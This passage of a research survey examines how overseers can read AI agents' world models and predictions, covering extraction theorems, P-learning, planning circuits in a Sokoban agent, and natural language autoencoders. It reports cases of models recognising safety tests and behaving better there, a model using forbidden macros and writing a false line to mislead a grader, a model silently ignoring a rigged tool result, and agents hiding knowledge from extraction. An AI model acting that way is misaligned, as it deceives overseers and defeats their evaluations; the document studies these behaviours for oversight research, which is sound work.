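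The result is less helpful for rare accidents. If a push broke the gate only 1% of the time, a perfect agent would bet on no breakages in any series of up to 68 pushes, just as it would if gates never broke. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents that have limited horizons or sometimes fail need not learn unlikely transitions.

They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce an outcome, which doesn't require knowing how likely that outcome is. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever the outcome's probability.

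### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the agents with the most experience, the procedure's average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For the agents with the least experience, it was still 0.155 at depth 600. The procedure worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

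However, each of these model-based agents learned a transition model and used it to choose between the alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction procedure, given only an agent's choices, can recover a transition model that the agent uses. It did not test model-free agents, so the claim that they must also contain a transition model depends on the theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives, succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and reveal nothing through its choices. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals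 that combine a huge number of them.

The extension oddly implies that an optimal agent must reveal the transition probabilities even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that after the first choice, the agent can achieve these goals by moving at random, since it has unlimited time. It needs the probability only to decide which alternative to bet on, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

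Other researchers question whether real agents meet the assumptions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calls the class of goals unnatural and instead studies agents that are optimal for a single reward. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires agents to be competent only on average over a distribution of tasks, and so derives only a partial model.

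### Recovering a model from action values

Many model-free agents learn more than a policy. They estimate the *action value* Q(s, a, g), the total future reward they can expect if they take action a in state s while pursuing goal g, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use these values to recover a transition model. The Bellman equation connects the two:

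Q(s, a, g) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

Here P is the transition model, and M(s′, g) is the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. In ordinary Q-learning, the environment supplies the transitions and the agent adjusts Q until the two sides of the equation are equal. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P-learning*, keeps Q fixed and adjusts P.

In the earlier example, a gate opens with probability 0.6 when pushed, breaks with probability 0.3 and stays shut with probability 0.1. If the agent's only goal is to get through, the value of pushing is 0.9. This is the combined probability that the gate opens or breaks, and it does not show how likely each one is. If the agent has also learned values for a second goal, getting through without damage, for which only an open gate is worth 1, the value of pushing for that goal is 0.6. The probability of breakage must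 therefore be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the gate staying shut.

With the first goal alone, the answer would depend on the researcher's starting guess. If P-learning starts with the three outcomes equally likely and keeps the probabilities valid, it ends with a 0.45 chance of breakage. If it starts at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it stays there, because the first two probabilities already add up to 0.9. An overseer could mistake either result for something the agent had learned. Running the method from several starting guesses would expose the problem.

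The number of goals needed depends on the environment. If it is deterministic and finite, almost any single reward is enough, because each state then usually has a different value, so the agent's Q can be used to identify which state comes next. If actions have random outcomes, the general result requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer are enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes. Letcher and colleagues also prove that values for one reward under many policies and discount rates can't generally replace values for many rewards.

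In practice, recovering an environment's dynamics often took fewer goals than the theory requires. In FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, P-learning recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind sometimes disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

In Reacher, the researchers trained agents to move the arm's fingertip to four positions. The agents' action values had a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. P-learning compares values from the same network at successive states, so errors the values share may partly cancel.

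The researchers then trained three new policies entirely inside the recovered model and tested them in the real simulator. One had to reach a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal, another a particular pair of joint angles, and the third particular joint velocities, although no training reward had depended directly on velocity. All three did nearly as well as the best possible policies. An overseer who judged the original agents by the four tasks they could perform would have missed how much else could be done with their values.

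Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent had four position goals and the other had four velocity goals. The transition models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers suggest that agents with very different aims can encode similar models. But they used the same extraction method on both agents, which could also explain the shared errors, so agreement between two recovered models is weak evidence that either is right.

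Across Reacher networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. But P-learning doesn't apply to agents that learn no action values, and the researchers have not tested it in partially observed or very large environments.

### Careful or ignorant?

An overseer most needs to know where an agent's predictions are wrong, but the theorem is about recovering the true transition probabilities from a competent agent. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this purpose. If the agent chooses nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Robot B from the first section, whose transition model never lets a locked gate break, would always bet on the smaller number of breakages, and the procedure would correctly show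 that the robot expects almost none. However, the variant assumes that the agent has a model.

The published procedure also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. Suppose another robot knows that gates break with probability 0.4 but has learned never to damage property. Asked to choose between breaking the gate at most three times in ten pushes and breaking it more than three times, it picks the first, even though the second is more likely to succeed. It picks the lower range whatever the threshold. The procedure would therefore return an estimate of 0.05 for both this robot and Robot B, and the overseer couldn't tell the careful robot from the ignorant one.

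An agent that wanted to hide what it knew could give the same answers. Extraction therefore works best on agents that will pursue harmful goals in a test as readily as harmless ones, and developers usually do not want a deployed agent to have that property. P-learning does not ask the agent to choose, but it still needs values for rewards that distinguish the harmful outcome from the harmless one.

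### Plans inside a model-free agent

The network itself may provide more direct evidence. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether DRC, the Sokoban agent from the previous section, plans. They required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

At each layer, DRC has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

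When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added a direction that pointed the agent or box along the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

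| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random directions | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random directions, but the trained directions were much more effective on average. The edits also had an advantage over those in the language-agent experiments described earlier, because the researchers repeated part of each edit at every step.

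### The transition model in the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to read another DRC network's plan without probes. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, such as right. The paper classes 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the planned routes of boxes or the agent.

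Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for earlier probes, and editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probes. They conclude that the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

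They then examined the weights that connect the channels, and found that the network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets.
2. Weights called *plan extension kernels* extend each route by a square at a time. The kernel for "right" passes a high number from a square to the one on its right, which is where the box would be after a push. Other kernels work backward from the target or turn corners.
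3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route. The kernels carry these numbers back along it, so a dead end erases the moves that led there.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The kernels therefore encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative numbers reflect that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues call these parts of a transition model, even though the agent wasn't explicitly trained to learn one. They found the same kernels in four other trained networks. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 also enabled an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 board, which is good evidence that the kernels have the function the researchers attribute to them.

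Prediction is hard to separate from preference in this network. A high number in a path channel means the agent will push the box in that channel's direction, but Taufeeque and colleagues think the number also resembles an action value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. In Sokoban, a legal push always works, so what the agent intends for a box is nearly the same as what it expects to happen. If pushes sometimes failed, an overseer would need to know which of the two a path channel represented.

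The model also covers little beyond the task. As the previous section showed, DRC's activations did not help predict steps onto the blue square, and for the same reason they may not represent damage that does not affect the reward.

### Are these the agent's predictions?

A sceptic would say that a model recovered from an agent's choices is the overseer's rather than the agent's. An agent could store an answer for each test goal and never compute a probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly warns that an earlier theorem, which recovers a causal model from agents that adapt to changed environments, doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents that model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

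A defender would answer that an agent can't consistently switch at the right k by luck. The policy is computed from the activations, so the activations must contain the information in some form. A table covering every goal would also be too large to store, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. The sceptic can reply that the proof uses only about n goals for each probability, and a table for those could be small.

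The two could agree about what the recovered model is good for. An overseer can use it to forecast how an agent will choose between unfamiliar goals without knowing how the agent works. But suppose a robot pushes a gate, and its earlier choices imply a 0.4 chance that pushing will break it. The robot may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or it may have pushed out of habit without using that information. The recovered model can't distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence that the robot planned the damage.

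A sceptic can object that the Sokoban circuit's kernels can't be queried like DreamerV3's transition model, because they extend routes instead of predicting the result of any action an overseer chooses. The network is also unusually easy to read, since its channels have the same layout as the board, but the researchers still couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Richens and colleagues argue that evidence from editing a network can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited representation already assumes that it has a causal model.

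The defender can point out that the edits could have failed, and that edits in random directions usually did. The kernels are also part of the computation the agent uses to choose a move from the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, though they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

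The kernels' output can therefore reasonably be called the agent's predictions about where a push will lead. Calling a recovered model's output the agent's predictions requires more evidence. Researchers could edit the part of a network that seems to represent how easily gates break, then extract the model again and observe the agent's behavior. If the recovered probability of a gate breaking and the agent's willingness to push both changed as expected, the model would describe something the agent uses.

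## Can a language agent's predictions about its own actions be read?

A language agent's predictions about its own actions can appear in the reasoning it writes before acting, in the output of a simulator, and in its activations. Predictions in the first two are easy to read, but the agent may not act on them. Researchers have recovered beliefs and plans from activations, but they have very little direct evidence about what a language agent expects its actions to cause.

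It is easy to confuse what an agent plans to do with what it predicts will happen. If an overseer finds that a coding agent's next command will delete a folder, the overseer knows the agent's plan but not whether it expects to lose a few temporary files or a customer's only records. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes anticipation, which estimates what would follow from an action, from planning, which ranks the actions.

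### Predictions in written reasoning

An agent's reasoning may not mention what an action will do. In *ANTE* (2026), Ge, Ruan and colleagues trained coding agents to make a forecast every time. Before each command, the agent writes:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast of whether a test will pass, and whether the command will finish without an error
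- a decision to trust the forecast or to abstain

The summary states what the agent believes about the present, and the forecast states what it expects to happen if it takes an action. A program compares the forecast with what happens when the command runs. Training improves the forecasts. In the largest agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, the share of correct forecasts on steps with a clear test result rose from 44% to 69%.

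The decision to trust a forecast also gives an overseer a rough idea of the agent's confidence. The agent earns α for trusting a correct forecast and loses γ for trusting a wrong one, where γ = αq/(1 − q) and q is a target accuracy. If the forecast is right with probability p, trusting it earns pα − (1 − p)γ on average, which is positive only when p is above q. Abstaining also carries a small penalty, so the agent should start trusting slightly below the target. For example, if q is 0.75, α is 1 and the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, then γ is 3 and trusting is the better choice whenever p is above 0.7.

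The forecasts cover little of what might worry an overseer. For example, a forecast that a command will finish without an error can be correct even if the command deletes the wrong folder. The summary is even less reliable, because nothing checks it during reinforcement learning.

The agent writes its forecast before its command, so the forecast can influence the command but doesn't have to. Ge and colleagues also tested a version in which the system uses the forecast to choose the command. When the agent abstains or predicts failure, it writes three alternatives, each with its own forecast, and the system runs the option with the most promising forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, this raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 46.2% to 48.6%. The largest agent's rate rose only from 57.2% to 57.8%, less than the variation between runs.

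An agent can also learn to predict well without using its predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what it would see next in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They rewarded one copy for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different step, and a third at random. They then asked each copy to predict the results of 1,200 new steps and measured how often it completed a task in a single attempt.

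| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed, with a list of possible actions | Tasks completed, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| True next observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 14.34% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations made much worse predictions but played almost as well with the list, and better without it. Che and colleagues also compared the first two trained copies at 710 fixed decision points, measuring how many times more probable each copy rated the real next observation than a mismatched one. This ratio was typically about 9,800 times larger for the copy trained on true observations. After reasoning, though, the two copies chose similar actions.

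In one case, the copy trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then tried it "just in case" and succeeded. An overseer who relied on the written prediction would have expected a different action.

Ge and colleagues tested whether learning to predict improves an agent's play. Their agents did not have to write a forecast before each move, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents ignore forecasts they have just written. The largest agent outperformed a similar agent trained without forecasts, by 57.2% to 51.0%. But the main comparisons don't include an agent trained on mismatched forecasts, so accurate prediction may not explain all of the improvement.

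In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), Wang, Wu and Xu built a game-playing agent in which a language model writes a prediction of the next state and reward for each possible action. The agent takes the action with the best predicted outcome. After each game, the model revises a written list of the game's rules, which it uses for later predictions. An overseer can therefore read part of the agent's transition model as text and check it for mistakes.

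The agent reached a 54% success rate in Minesweeper, while a version that didn't work out the rules improved very little. The model's predictions depend on its weights as well as the written rules, so correcting a rule might not correct every prediction that depends on it.

Training can also reward a model for accurate predictions. In *WMLLM* (2026), Li, Ran and colleagues had a model design molecules and output predictions of their properties before an evaluator measured them. The reward combined the molecule's quality with the prediction's accuracy. This may teach the model to favour molecules whose properties are easy to predict.

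### Predictions from a simulator

Developers can also use a language model as a simulator. It receives the agent's history and a proposed action, and writes what the agent would see next. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes two web agents, WMA and WebDreamer, that choose actions this way. The agent proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and a model scores the predicted results. The agent then takes the best-scoring action.

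An overseer can read all of these predictions before the agent acts, and the agent is designed to choose its actions based on them. But they come from the simulator, and the model that proposed the actions may have predicted different outcomes.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android apps and command-line terminals. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the simulator has to work out how much memory the script needs in order to predict that the script will run out of memory.

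An agent may see only part of what its action does. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the environment without producing informative output. A simulator could predict that output perfectly and give no sign that a file was gone. An overseer could then simulate a second command that lists the folder's contents, but would have to think to do so.

Some agents are free to ignore the simulator. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a separate model to warn an agent of likely problems, for example that a cup will come back empty because the tap is off. This model is instructed to describe the next observation without telling the agent what to do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* found that many agents tended not to call a simulator even when it would have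 helped, and that larger or more capable models were less likely to call one.

Other agents, like DreamerV3, use predicted consequences only to train the policy, which then acts without them. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* proposes WM-PPO, which also works this way.

### How natural language autoencoders work

An agent's activations are available even when it writes nothing down, but an ordinary probe can recover only the fact it was trained to find. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text without anyone choosing in advance which fact to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

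An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives the activation from one token at one layer, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

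‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models the researchers studied, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made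 the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A belief: "this is a test"

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, is a belief about the model's present situation. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

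In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by applying the NLA to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as aware if another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. In a test of destructive actions during coding, 16% of responses counted as aware, although the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations.

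Nobody can check these figures against the model's true belief, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief to see whether the figures changed too. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. In another experiment, they modified the model's activations using a direction associated with being tested. Adding the direction raised measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness.

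The measure therefore seems to rise and fall with the belief, but the percentages themselves mean little. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 200, independently each time, about 22% of responses would contain at least one false flag across their 50 tokens. The low rate in real conversations suggests that errors are much rarer there, but the result still depends strongly on how many tokens are checked. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

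A belief can also be hard to tell from a plan. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected a flaw in the training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The descriptions had pointed to a real problem, but they didn't show whether the model represented Russian because it believed the user was Russian, because it planned to answer in Russian, or both.

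### A plan: the rhyme chosen in advance

In the study's clearest example of a plan, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. It ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

Information about a later word may be in the activations only because it helps with the current one, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out. The researchers therefore tested whether changing the apparent plan would change the poem. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then changed the activation h at the end of the first line to

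h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always create a coherent new plan.

The result depends on where researchers intervene. Entirely replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA operated at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

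The experiment is good evidence that the model had chosen a word in advance. It doesn't show what the model expected to happen after using the word, such as whether the user would like the poem.

### An expected consequence: which answer earns a reward

One experiment comes closer to reading a predicted consequence. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded only even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model knew even numbers would earn a reward and was still considering both odd and even answers.

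The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. They turned the edit into a direction, as in the poem, and added that direction to the activation of one token near the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

This edit only replaced words such as "reward" with "penalty", so it changed a stated consequence and not the answer itself, whereas the poem edit contained the word the researchers wanted the model to write. The change in the answers is therefore evidence that the model had represented the consequence of each answer and used this to choose.

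The evidence is limited, however. The prompt stated the consequence outright, so the model only had to read the rule rather than predict an effect from its own knowledge of the world. The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a less artificial case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to someone grading the work and presented the line as a way to mislead them. If the descriptions are right, the model was predicting how a grader would react, which is the kind of prediction that strategic deception requires. But the researchers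 don't report editing that expectation to see whether the model would stop adding the false line.

### When the description is wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false claims, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing in isolation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

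The researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes or expects. The reconstructor is only a weak substitute. On average, deleting true claims from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was unreliable for individual claims.

The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that are not in the activation. This is a particular problem for predicted consequences, because the verbalizer is a language model that can work out what an action would do. Suppose an agent's activations represent a command to delete a folder, but no expectation about what will be lost. The verbalizer might add that the user will lose their records, and an overseer would wrongly conclude that the agent had predicted the loss.

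A description can also omit a prediction that the activation contains. The NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and omitting a prediction that affects only a small part of an activation adds little to the reconstruction error. If a description contains no warning of harm, an overseer therefore can't conclude that the agent expects none. Reading the descriptions for every activation in a long transcript is also impractical, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each one.

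NLAs are still useful for finding possibilities to investigate. Anthropic tested auditing agents on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Agents with an NLA discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that created it. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### A map and a plan in a grid world

Probes allow a more exact comparison between an agent's beliefs and its plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in text grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, similar to the one Okcu and colleagues used.

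The researchers trained one probe to identify what was in each cell, which gives a map of the agent's surroundings. They trained another to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its prediction of an early move to work out a later one. They applied both probes before and after the agent reasoned.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
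|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of a cell | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Below 7.3% | 0.1% |

The probe's map was approximate, usually placing the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions but often missing walls. In 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells and the more flexible probe identified 75.7%. Much of the information is therefore not encoded linearly in the activations.

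After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to recover from its activations, but the map and longer sequences of moves were harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings and the longer route towards the immediate choice. An overseer who wants to know where the agent is heading may therefore learn more from its activations before it reasons.

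The figures for longer sequences are weak evidence of a plan. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, since an agent often moves in the same direction several times in a row. If it repeated its previous move 60% of the time, guessing one random direction for all five moves would be right 3.2% of the time. The probe's 7.3% beats that by much less than it beats the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The agent also reasoned again before each move, so it may have chosen some of the later moves only when it reached them.

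Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. Some of these mistakes could come from false beliefs about the surroundings. But an open grid often has more than one good move, so a wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance.

Changing the activations where the probes worked had little effect on the agent's choice of move. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the choice only when they replaced them at every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or those just before the answer. It is therefore unclear whether the agent uses the map and plan that the probes recovered. The belief-action gap measured by Okcu and colleagues raises the same problem.

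Moves in this grid world always have the same effect, so an overseer with an accurate map and plan could calculate where the agent will end up. The agent may not have made that calculation itself, so reading its prediction would require a third probe for where it expects to be after the move.

### What agents expect from their tools

For language agents, most actions that matter are tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email. Several studies have examined activations around these calls. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues changed a single verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss", and traced how this switched the model from calling a tool to answering directly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a linear probe to detect whether a model needed a tool. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested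 probes for mistaken tool calls in 18 models.

These probes could help an overseer learn whether an agent is about to call a tool, or whether the call contains an error. They don't show what the agent expects the call to return or change. No published study appears to have trained a probe to read that expectation and then tested whether the expectation affects the agent's choice. The direct evidence that anyone can read such predictions from a language agent's activations is therefore mainly the fragile reward experiment and a few descriptions, such as the one about the grader.

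Another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases comes close. They asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this.

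The model may have predicted that the tool would return 491, or it may only have represented the answer to the problem. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by telling the model in advance that the tool always adds one to the answer. If the model's activations then contained 491 as the answer and 492 as the expected output before the tool ran, researchers would have found both a belief about arithmetic and a prediction about the tool. They could then change only the predicted output and see whether the model still chose to use the tool.

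## Where should research effort go for language agents and for model-based reinforcement learning?

For now, most research effort on language agents should go into detecting lies and awareness of being tested, with a smaller project on what agents expect their commands to do. For a robot that plans with a learned simulator, engineers should first check whether the simulator's predictions come true. The priorities are different because the systems differ in four ways.

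| | Language agent | Agent that searches with a learned transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers locate the transition model? | Not yet, unless developers add a simulator | Yes, it is a component with known inputs and outputs |
| Can they check what they read? | Only indirectly for many beliefs | Yes for predictions, by waiting to see what happens |
| Does the agent use what they read? | Sometimes, and often weakly | Yes, because the search chooses actions by their predicted results |
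| How widely do people use such systems? | Very widely, for example to write software | Mostly in research, games and robotics |

DreamerV3 falls between the two columns, because it has a separate transition model but acts without searching.

The last row could change. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a large network trained on enough text, video and simulations. Yann LeCun thinks a world model will require a new kind of architecture. If the two companies are right, the most widely used agents may never have a separate transition model to inspect.

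### Checking a prediction and checking a belief

Suppose two robots each push a locked gate ten times, with someone repairing it whenever it breaks, and it breaks four times for each. Robot A predicted a 0.4 chance of breakage every time, and Robot B predicted 0. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the predicted probability and x is 1 if the gate broke and 0 if it didn't. Robot A scores 0.24 and Robot B scores 0.40, and lower is better. Ten pushes are enough to raise suspicion about Robot B's transition model.

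If an overseer blocks every push that a robot's model predicts will do damage, nobody learns which of those predictions were false. Predictions of rare harms are also hard to check. If an action causes damage once in 10,000 attempts, engineers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some beliefs are just as easy to check. If an agent believes a gate is locked, an engineer can try the gate. But later events won't show whether a coding agent thought it was in a test. Researchers can test a readout of that belief only indirectly, as they did with natural language autoencoders, and the readout may still be wrong about the case an overseer cares about.

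A language agent's predictions are harder to check than the robots' scores suggest. Suppose a command is documented as archiving a folder but actually deletes it. An agent that trusts the documentation expects the folder to be archived. A probe trained on what commands really do might answer "delete" and be scored as correct, even though the agent expected something else. Checking the probe's answer against the outcome shows whether the answer was true, but not whether the agent predicted it. A separate simulator mostly avoids this problem because its output is the prediction.

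### Working on problems that current models already have

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, then choose a *proxy task*, which they can measure on a current model and which should show whether they are making progress.

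The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief that it is being tested. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's safety tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that a single pair of prompts was enough. The difference might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it, though Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

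The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. They got better at reconstructing activations from the features but did not learn whether the features were useful. When they turned to proxy tasks, they found that sparse autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that simple probes worked better for a concept chosen in advance. An agent's expectation that a command will delete files is a concept chosen in advance, so a simple probe is a sensible place to start.

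Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, objects that researchers have no reliable way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real problem. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways their proxy could fail, but Amer points out that they don't say who should do this, when or how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that trying to improve a score tends to crowd out understanding.

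A proxy task can itself test understanding, which answers the second complaint. For example, researchers can predict what a change to a network will do, then make the change. Amer's objection is harder to answer. A lie detector can keep scoring well on old lies while models learn new ones, and researchers may find out only when they catch a new lie by other means. This would be less of a problem for probes for the effects of commands, because every new command produces a new outcome to check them against.

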